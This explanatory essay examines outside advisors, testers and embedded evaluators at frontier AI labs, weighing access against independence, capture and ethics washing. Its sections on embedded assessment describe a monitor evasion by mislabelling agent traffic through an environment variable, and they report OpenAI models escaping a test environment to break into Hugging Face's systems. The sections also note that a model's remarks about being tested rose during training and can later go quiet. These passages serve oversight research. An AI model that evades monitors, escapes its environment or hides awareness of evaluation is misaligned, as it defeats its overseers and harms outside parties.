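# Outside advisors to frontier AI labs: access, influence and independence

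## What outside advisors do and how they are tied to AI labs

Companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly invite outsiders to advise them, test their products, sit on their boards or write about them. These outsiders have included psychologists, safety researchers, ethicists, civil-society figures and journalists, and the company usually decides whom to invite and what to show them. In January 2026, for example, the experts OpenAI had picked to advise it on users' well-being unanimously opposed its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting.

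People disagree about what outside advisors' ties to AI labs accomplish. Some think invited experts can change decisions that outside critics learn of only afterwards. Others think experts who accept an invitation lose some freedom to criticise, while the company gains a reputation for caution. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of terms, especially "independent", so the terms need to be defined first.

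### Terms

A *frontier AI lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier systems as "general-purpose systems capable of performing a wide range of tasks", which sets them apart from programs with a single use, such as reading X-rays.

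An *outside advisor* is anyone not employed by a lab who advises, tests, oversees or reports on it with its cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked both with and without such cooperation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past tests and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. METR was an outside advisor when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a partner in August 2025. Six weeks earlier, it had reported on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement, so it was not acting as an outside advisor.

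*Access* is what a lab lets an outsider see beyond what is public, and whom it lets them talk to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought (their unedited written reasoning). Labs may limit whom outsiders can talk to. Apollo Research evaluators working inside OpenAI must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

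*Independence* is the freedom to reach and publish an unfavourable conclusion without losing pay, access or position because of it. A tenured professor with no lab funding has more of it than a consultant who hopes for another contract from the lab they advise.

An advisor's *influence* is the difference between what the lab decided and what it would have decided without the advisor. Suppose an outside tester finds a flaw and the lab fixes it. If the lab's own staff would have found the flaw a week later, the tester's influence was to get it fixed a week sooner. No one can observe what the lab would otherwise have decided, so claims about influence, including the labs' own, nearly always rest on someone's account of what would have happened.

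*Capture* is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, knowingly or not. For example, a bank inspector who has spent ten years in the same bank's offices and lunches with its managers may come to find their lending reasonable out of habit, without any bribe. *Ethics washing* is the use of ethics bodies or advisors for reputation while decisions stay the same, as when a company publicizes an ethics panel but never brings it a decision that is still open. Capture changes the overseer's judgement, but ethics washing can happen even when advisors object at every meeting, because the company still gains reputation from their association with it.

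### Six kinds of tie, from loosest to closest

The loosest tie is an interview. A reporter or scholar requests one, the lab offers an executive or researcher, and the relationship may last an hour. Reporting that depends on a subject's continued willingness to grant interviews or entry is called access journalism.

Informal consultation is a slightly closer tie, in which a lab asks an expert's opinion on a particular matter, usually without a title or an announcement. OpenAI consulted experts this way while designing parental controls, before it formed its well-being council, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). An advisory council is a standing, public arrangement. The company chooses the members and meets them regularly, but their advice does not bind it. When OpenAI introduced its council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

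Outside testers give labs findings about a model, often before its release. Most have worked through an API, a software connection for sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Some testers charge for their work. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though labs supply access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter use of a model. Testers are not always free to publish their findings. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys labs on their safety practices, that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside a model.

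An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues set the standard as parity with the employees who do comparable risk assessments, or with senior researchers on alignment (the study of whether models pursue the aims their developers intend). Actual agreements vary. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's six embedded evaluators. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, however, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI, takes no fee.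 Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warned that its access would fall short of an employee's.

The closest tie is a seat on a board of directors, or on a trust that elects directors, because the seat carries a vote.

Terms differ from one agreement to the next, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Tie | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can end it | What the outsider sees | What they may publish |
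|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The lab, by accepting the request | The interviewer's employer | Either side, at any moment | Whatever the interviewee chooses to tell | Anything on the record |
| Informal consultation | The lab | Often nobody; sometimes the lab | Either side | The question at hand and any drafts the lab shares | Their own opinions, minus anything confidential |
| Advisory council | The lab | The lab, if anyone | The lab; members can resign | Briefings by the lab's staff | Their own opinions, within any confidentiality agreement |
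| Testing | The lab, by invitation or contract | The lab, or the tester's donors | The lab, by withholding the next model | A model, often before release, mostly from a distance | Findings, often after the lab has reviewed them |
| Embedded evaluation | The lab, which may vet each person | The lab (Accenture at Anthropic) or the evaluator (Transluce at OpenAI) | The lab; some pilots have a fixed term | Some internal models, records and staff | Their own report, minus redactions |
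| Board or trust seat | Sitting members, trustees or shareholders, under the company's charter | Usually the company | The same bodies, under the charter | Confidential papers and senior executives | Very little while serving |

### Why one party controls both access and its terms

The company that built a model has its training data, logs and unreleased versions, and the staff who know where the problems are. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that because labs hold this information, they largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before publication,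 as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

Outsiders so far have little legal right to access AI labs. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state certify evaluation organisations but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have also committed to using qualified independent evaluators. Otherwise, outsiders must negotiate access with each lab.

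Some of the restrictions labs ask for in that bargain have good reasons, which get stronger as the access gets deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the material could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. Charnock and colleagues add that people working on site will come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervision, limits on what evaluators take out of the building, and contractual cooling-off periods.

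Advisors with more access tend to have less freedom to publish. A researcher who uses only the public version of a model can publish anything but doesn't see what happens before release. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but under the agreement it may not publish results about such models. The full findings go instead to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

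Evaluators also face pressure that doesn't come from their contracts, because labs replace their models every few months and access loses its value unless the lab renews it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment early in 2027 but had not settled the details by mid-November 2026, so Transluce may well be writing up its first assessment while negotiating the next. That is no reason to expect a lenient report, and Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. Still, an evaluator in this position risks losing future access if it offends the lab, unlike a critic who has no access.

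More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking labs to reduce that pressure. Its conditions include funding that leaves evaluators confident they will be paid even after an unflattering finding, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

### Independence in fact and independence in appearance

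Financial auditors have long distinguished between independence in fact and independence in appearance, and an evaluator can have either one without the other. An auditor is independent in fact if their judgement is free of the client's interests, and independent in appearance if no circumstances would lead a reasonable, informed person to doubt that.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was probably independent in fact but not in appearance. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, on the informal understanding that it was checking for confidential material, and METR (2026) wrote that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers have only METR's word that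 nothing changed, though an evaluator trying to flatter OpenAI would be unlikely to have disclosed that OpenAI could block its conclusions.

A nonprofit evaluator can take no fee from a lab and own no shares in it, and its staff can still think much as the lab's staff do. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators who share professional and social networks with lab employees and hold similar views on AI risk. Citing earlier work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, they warn of an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny even if every contract were in order.

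METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. The ties are a fair reason for doubt, but they are weak evidence that any particular METR finding was wrong, since many people can be critical of their friends.

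Money raises the same difficulty, as Anthropic has more or less conceded. Stanciuc reported that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture, it added that pooled or government funding would be better. Appearances matter because legislators or worried parents reading a favourable evaluation cannot know the evaluator's state of mind. They have to judge the evaluation by who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who could cut the text.

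### Chronology

- January 2014: Google buys the London AI company DeepMind and promises an ethics board.
- March and April 2019: Google announces an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolves it.
- March 2023: METR reports on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.
- September 2023: Anthropic makes public its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
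- 14 October 2025: OpenAI introduces its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.
- March 2026: METR carries out what Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic.
- July and August 2026: METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate an incident from inside OpenAI.
- 12 September 2026: Altman pledges employee-like access for independent evaluators, following a similar pledge by Anthropic; the date is from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
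- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

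## The case for working closely with the labs

Most people who make this case have worked closely with labs themselves or are planning how others should. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the evaluation project that became METR. On the AXRP podcast (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024), she said METR mostly tries to have sensible opinions about what labs should do and to advise them when it can. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, have written the most detailed defence of embedded assessment. Supporters' arguments concern what outsiders cannot see, when advice arrives, whom companies trust, and who would otherwise take the job.

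### Some risks are visible only from inside

A lab can cause serious harm before it releases anything. Its staff run unreleased models as agents that act on their own inside the company's systems, and the danger depends on what those agents have permission to do and whether anyone is monitoring them. Someone who tests the finished model through an API can't see any of this, so the public can hear about these risks from someone other than the company only if an outsider has access inside the lab.

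METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 is the best example. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The system relied on labels showing which traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, mislabelled an agent's traffic and made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

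Charnock and colleagues claim five benefits for embedded assessment. One is that evaluators can judge risks that depend on a lab's own systems and habits. A lab could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but the copy would soon be out of date because the lab often changes its models' tools and permissions, and the testers could not easily confirm that it was accurate.

Supporters of working closely with the labs see the main benefit as deeper access to sensitive information, which a lab can grant more safely on its own premises. Deep remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose defences may be weaker than the lab's. On site, evaluators can use company devices in supervised rooms. Credential theft is a realistic worry. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year, though the key worked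 only for public models.

Evaluators on site can also follow up more easily when something looks odd. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate, they asked how the company had compiled the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps.

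Evaluators who work closely with labs may also find weaknesses before those weaknesses cause damage. If something goes wrong, evaluators who already have a contract, logins and a working knowledge of the systems can start investigating sooner. Labs have a financial reason to want both benefits. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and delayed research at great cost.

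There is good evidence that working closely with the labs helps outsiders find weaknesses. METR found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and in October 2026 it published others that its own evaluator and one from Redwood had found in OpenAI's monitoring. The claim that close work also speeds up the response to incidents is still a forecast. The Hugging Face investigation shows why prior arrangements might help, but it also shows that evaluators can be on site without seeing what they need. They had six days, could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

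Some evidence also disappears before a model's release. Charnock and colleagues cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate of remarks that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later stop voicing such thoughts, so the released version may show no trace of them. But labs could let outsiders test intermediate versions through an API, so this supports wider access more than it supports having advisors work inside the lab.

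All of this helps the public only if evaluators are allowed to use what they learn, and for years they mostly were not. Barnes told AXRP in 2024 that METR worked with labs under nondisclosure agreements and had to ask permission to publish anything. People wanted an organisation that would warn them if a lab was failing, but she said "no one should consider us to be doing this kind of thing." Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that outside testing can improve a lab's own risk assessment even if the results stay private, but that it makes the lab accountable to the public only if the evaluator can publish.

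METR's terms have improved since then. In October 2025 it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR had read the unredacted text, so it could tell everyone else that the redactions were, on balance, justified (METR, 2025), which no outsider without access could have done. METR still limits what its own staff may know. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename.

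Other people accept that someone must see inside the labs but object to access that depends on an invitation. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR to help. That would be better than the present arrangement, but until it exists, the choice is between evaluators the lab has invited and no evaluators at all.

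### Advice costs less to follow before the decision

The longer a company has worked on a plan, the more it costs to change. Critics without access usually find out about a model when it is released, after the company has paid for the training and announced the product. An advisor who hears of the plan earlier can ask for the same change when it would cost the company much less. A board seat, like the one that came with a 2017 grant to OpenAI from the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the strongest form of this early access.

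Barnes applied this reasoning to training in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. She said that once a company has spent an enormous sum on a model, it finds it hard not to use the model, especially internally, and that thieves can steal the model as soon as it exists. She would rather the company check before a large training run how close its current models are to being dangerous and which safeguards will be ready in time, and then decide how big a step is safe. She suggested that testing just before release could do harm if it delays the release, since outside experts can at least examine a public model and raise the alarm.

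By that standard, most outside testing has come too late, because labs have typically brought testers in once the model was finished. Barnes said some labs mainly wanted METR to promise to evaluate every model on request, so they could say they had done an evaluation.

The best evidence for early advice comes from responsible scaling policies, in which a lab commits to stop scaling up its models if their abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. METR developed the idea, gave labs feedback on their drafts and helped them overcome internal obstacles. METR says that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Barnes thought Anthropic's policy was clear about when the company would stop. She was less impressed by the security section of OpenAI's, which she remembered as promising good security without committing to halt if the company didn't have it.

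Working with the labs changed METR's proposal too. METR first thought of writing one set of rules for everyone, but learned that a given safeguard could be easy for one lab and hard for another. Google, for instance, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive data, and OpenAI didn't. Barnes said rules that covered every case would have been either very complicated or far too strict, so METR let each lab name its own red lines and hoped that general pressure would tighten them. An advisor at a distance would probably not have known enough to make that change. But an advisor who had grown used to asking for what companies would accept would probably have made it too, and Barnes's account doesn't rule out that explanation.

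Another drawback of early advice is that few people ever see it. A lab that drops a risky plan after a private conversation doesn't announce it, and a lab that ignores the advice usually doesn't either. METR avoided this in at least one case. In October 2025 it published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Early advice mattered more than usual for gpt-oss because anyone can download the model's weights, and OpenAI cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

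### Companies tell more to people they trust

A lab has little reason to confide in someone who will treat every admission as a scandal. If companies get worse press for publishing an awkward finding than for publishing nothing, they will learn to publish nothing. Barnes raised this concern when 80,000 Hours asked her about a safety document in which OpenAI had raised its danger rating for a model without much explanation. She said she wanted to avoid "penalising for more transparency," though she also called the general standard of evaluation inadequate. She had earlier compared METR to the people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, as opposed to those who write angry letters or make undercover recordings.

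METR's access has grown in the way this argument predicts. In 2024 Barnes could point to a few early tests and some free credits. By early 2026 four companies were showing METR their best internal models, and an Anthropic employee was the first to propose the test of the company's monitoring. This was months before the Hugging Face incident, so public alarm over the incident cannot explain the growth. New transparency laws may have helped, so trust may not be the whole explanation.

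In a note to its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgements along the way. Any company could drop out silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

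Dropping a weak, marginal claim is ordinary good editing, but the note doesn't show whether METR would have been as quick to drop a weak claim that made a company look good. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a legislator or customer would want to know which of the four companies was the most careful, and METR was one of the few organisations that could offer an informed opinion.

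Still, working closely with the labs has not stopped METR from criticising the industry. In May 2026 Barnes issued a public warning, reproduced in Haggstrom (2026), *The situation we are in*. She wrote that experts were not on top of the situation, that labs were "chaotic and rushed," and that AI capable of causing human extinction was quite possibly a few years away. OpenAI still brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident that summer, and a METR team started work inside Anthropic in October. So METR kept its place in the industry despite her harsh criticism. But she named no company, and a specific accusation against one would be a harder test.

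Barnes's own history shows how easily such ties can go unnoticed. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She told AXRP that she had more or less forgotten the clause. She said it made little difference because a nondisclosure agreement already covered any inside information she had, and she had sold all her OpenAI shares by the end of 2023.

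### If a careful person declines, someone else will accept

Candidates are most likely to use this argument to persuade themselves. It assumes that the lab will fill the role whatever they decide, that the next person would be less careful, and that their reputation won't give the lab more credibility than their work justifies.

The argument that someone else would do the job worse can excuse almost anything, because a censor can always say that the next censor would cut more. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to say what they would refuse, and METR has done so. It does not charge labs and cannot accept donations from their employees. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR had turned labs down when their offer was too laborious or would not have given meaningful assurance about safety. METR thus compares accepting a role with leaving it empty, as well as with letting someone else fill it.

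Barnes is also sceptical of a related argument, that safety-minded people should take jobs at labs to shift their colleagues' views. She thinks the record of that approach "looks pretty bad," since many who tried it gave up and left. She makes exceptions for people who are good at office politics and for those who will implement safety measures at the company. Outside advisors are in a different position from employees, but those who hope to change views at a company just by being there will probably fare no better.

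The assumption that a replacement is waiting is also doubtful for embedded assessments, where it matters most. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do them, and Barnes wrote in May 2026 that METR was struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments were asking for. A lab that METR turns down can hire a consulting firm, but it can't easily find an equally qualified evaluator, which gives METR a reason to hold out for better terms. The assumption holds better for a single seat on an advisory council, which plenty of psychologists could fill, but for the same reason one member's refusal has little effect on the company.

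### What would count against closeness

The case for working closely with the labs would be much weaker if embedded evaluators kept publishing things that anyone could have learned through an API, but the monitoring tests at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that access reveals more than that. The case would also be weaker if a lab cut off an evaluator after a harsh report, or if evaluators with access were consistently milder than those without it about facts available to both.

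The most damaging evidence against the argument from trust would be a lab withdrawing after reading a draft it disliked. Under the rules of METR's 2026 pilot, readers might never have learned of such a withdrawal. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way to ease companies' fears about their reputations. Such clauses may well persuade more labs to take part, but they would also hide the cases that critics of closeness most need to see. Anyone confident in the argument from trust should therefore want every withdrawal made public.

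## The case for keeping a distance

The case for refusing such ties is older than today's AI labs. By 2001 drug and biotechnology companies were paying bioethicists, the academics who study the ethics of medicine, to consult for them and sit on their advisory boards. Elliott (2001), who worked at a university bioethics centre himself, wrote in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs." He named well-known bioethicists who did this work and the companies they advised.

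Critics of the AI industry have since made much the same case, which combines several worries. A company may choose advisors who already agree with it. Advisors may depend on being asked back, and their judgement may shift unintentionally as they get to know the staff. Their names may help the company whatever they advise. The company may also decide which questions they consider. A remedy for one of these problems often does not solve the others. An advisor who refuses a fee, for instance, has still accepted an invitation and lent the company their name.

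### Companies choose agreeable people

Because experts disagree, a company can get a favourable opinion without bribing anyone. Humanitas quotes Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, as saying that with a little "asking or shopping around you can find a group that will be congenial." In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer made the same point about AI, saying that companies can support people whose sincere convictions happen to match theirs, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. Other interviewees said that companies promote like-minded academics by giving them seats on advisory boards, endowed professorships and money that frees them from teaching.

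Companies can tilt a whole field by choosing which researchers to support, even if everyone in it is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists funding and promoting chosen researchers among the ways industry shapes research, and notes that many such techniques involve no fraud, so companies avoid public censure. The favoured researchers can hire more students and publish more papers, so their views become more common even if nobody changes their mind.

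A panel of admirers would convince few people, so a shrewd company would invite mild critics instead. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) accuses tech companies of trying to neutralise criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics," often AI ethics institutions that take the industry's present form as given.

It is hard to tell from a single invitation whether a company is choosing outsiders who admire it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR access after Barnes had publicly called the labs chaotic and rushed, which doesn't look like choosing admirers. But METR and the labs broadly agree on which dangers matter most, so an invitation to someone who thought the labs were worrying about the wrong dangers would be better evidence of openness.

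### Advisors need to be asked back

In 2000 the Hastings Center's journal published a special issue on the antidepressant Prozac, including an article especially critical of the drug industry. Elliott, who helped put the issue together, recounts that Prozac's maker, Eli Lilly, then withdrew its yearly gift of $25,000, the center's largest annual corporate donation, and cited the issue as its reason. Some bioethicists were encouraged that the editors had published anyway. Others thought the incentive itself was the problem, since funders would eventually get their way if editors faced enough such choices.

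Fear of losing money can also influence an institution without any threat from the funder. David Healy, who had written the critical article, mentioned his worries about Prozac and suicide in a lecture at a Toronto clinic that had just appointed him to a post. The clinic, which had received $1.5 million from Lilly, soon withdrew the appointment. It denied that Lilly had anything to do with the decision, and Elliott conceded that nobody could know.

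The closest parallel in Elliott's article to today's outside testers is the commercial review board, a for-profit committee that companies pay to check the ethics of their experiments on people. A company that dislikes one board's decision can hire another, and a member who objects may lose their seat. Elliott opposed these boards because of such incentives, though he knew of no evidence that they did worse work than the mostly volunteer committees at hospitals and universities.

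AI researchers can depend on a company without taking its money. Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies hold, which gives those companies influence over universities that want to study AI. She compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. An evaluator that takes no fee but needs early access to a lab's next model depends on that lab in a similar way.

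Advisors may also come to depend on the honour and status that a role gives them, and even an unpaid seat on a lab's advisory council offers both. According to Elliott, Laurie Zoloth, then president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, thought these were the real temptation of corporate consulting.

### Judgement shifts without anyone intending it

Elliott's father, a family doctor, accepted samples and toys from drug salesmen and, like nearly all doctors, did not think they influenced him. BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?* summarises a later article in which Elliott cited research that doctors who accept gifts are more likely to prescribe the giver's drugs, even if they believe the gifts don't affect them. If advisors are no better at noticing their own bias, their assurances that nothing has changed are weak evidence, even when sincere.

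Familiarity can influence even an advisor who wants nothing from the company. An embedded evaluator with a guaranteed salary and no wish to return may still absorb the staff's sense of which risks are serious and which are far-fetched. Whittaker wrote that "collegial proximity" blurs the line between academic and industry workers, and urged scholars to discuss it openly despite the discomfort. A policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies and are probably influenced somewhat by that contact.

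An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about an exchange at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The researcher asked a circle of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. The story shows how common such ties are, but it also counts against the argument that familiarity softens criticism, because these people were still critics.

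### The name helps the company whatever the advice

Elliott argued that a policeman who takes money to overlook a speeding driver has accepted a bribe even if he then writes the ticket. People in positions of public trust, on this view, must be seen to be disinterested or their institutions will fall apart. By this reasoning, even excellent advice does not excuse taking a company's money, since the company can always respond to bad publicity by saying it consulted a team of ethicists.

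Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) examined the same practice in tech companies. A longer version, published in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a computing journal, made three moral objections to companies' ethics work. First, the work seldom benefits society, because the company funds and controls it. Second, companies seldom pursue it for the sake of inquiry. Third, even when people do the work in good faith and it helps, the company presents it as a public service while using it for its own ends. Better advice might make the work more beneficial, but it wouldn't resolve the third objection.

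Secrecy makes this worse. Apple barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions, according to Bietti. The public could learn that the companies had consulted ethicists but not what the ethicists said.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a related charge after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 52 members spent nine months writing ethics guidelines. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation, which is different from a company using ethics to improve its reputation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe* reproduces parts of the op-ed he published when the guidelines came out. He called them a compromise he was not proud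 of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He said that in the talk of trustworthy AI, ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy."

The guidelines may have delayed legislation, but they did not replace it. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group had stopped discussing laws the previous November for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time. That gave companies longer before any binding rules, although the looming deadline explains the pause without any plotting by industry. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans social scoring, one of the practices Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

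Advisors who speak out can take back some of the credibility they have lent. In 2020, while still members of the group, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked publicly in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether its ethicists had been only a fig leaf. Such public criticism would be much harder for an advisor who has signed a confidentiality agreement or hopes for another term.

### The company sets the questions

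Metzinger's account of the EU group also gives the best-known example of a narrowed agenda. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then pressed the group to drop the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, or 26 counting lobbying associations, while only four were experts in ethics. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that were mostly left out of the final version.

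People outside industry also narrowed the agenda. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become independent of people. Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in, and the section shrank to a hint in a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report both episodes, but only the one about red lines supports the charge against companies. The other suggests that a credible threat to resign can change a text in whichever direction the person making it prefers.

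A company that sets up its own panel can set the agenda before anyone joins. Facebook created an Oversight Board of outside experts to rule on controversial posts. Bietti granted that the board might bring some needed transparency, but objected that it drew attention to individual posts and left Facebook free to develop the News Feed algorithms, which determine what users see.

Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in embedded evaluation, warning that as evaluation on the labs' terms becomes normal, it "reinforces a narrow, developer-centered purpose" for independent evaluation. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check. But businesses that use models for purposes like screening rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to run one. The labs' new arrangements, and most of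 the laws under discussion, concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The warning is mainly a forecast, since Anthropic and OpenAI did not commit to embedding evaluators until September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues want public bodies to license evaluators, and they want those who pay for evaluations to be separate from those who carry them out, but they do not conclude that evaluators should stay outside the labs.

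### What policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence US government policy, but companies can influence their advisors through several of the same channels. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with people at think tanks in the EU and Britain. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI. They defined regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add their own, and said which mattered most in AI policy.

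| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some problems and away from others; promoting default standards |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, supplying computing power, promoting like-minded academics |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models; publicising flattering examples |
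| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events, personal ties |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Political donations, speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

Other channels, including the movement of staff between government and industry, came up in fewer than seven interviews. The counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how much it changes policy. The sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy at the time, though many worried about how much influence it had.

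Under agenda-setting, Wei and colleagues cite a think-tank executive who said that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Supporters of working with the labs regard those policies as their best example of good early advice. Whether the policies did good or harm depends on whether lawmakers would otherwise have written stricter rules, which nobody knows. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

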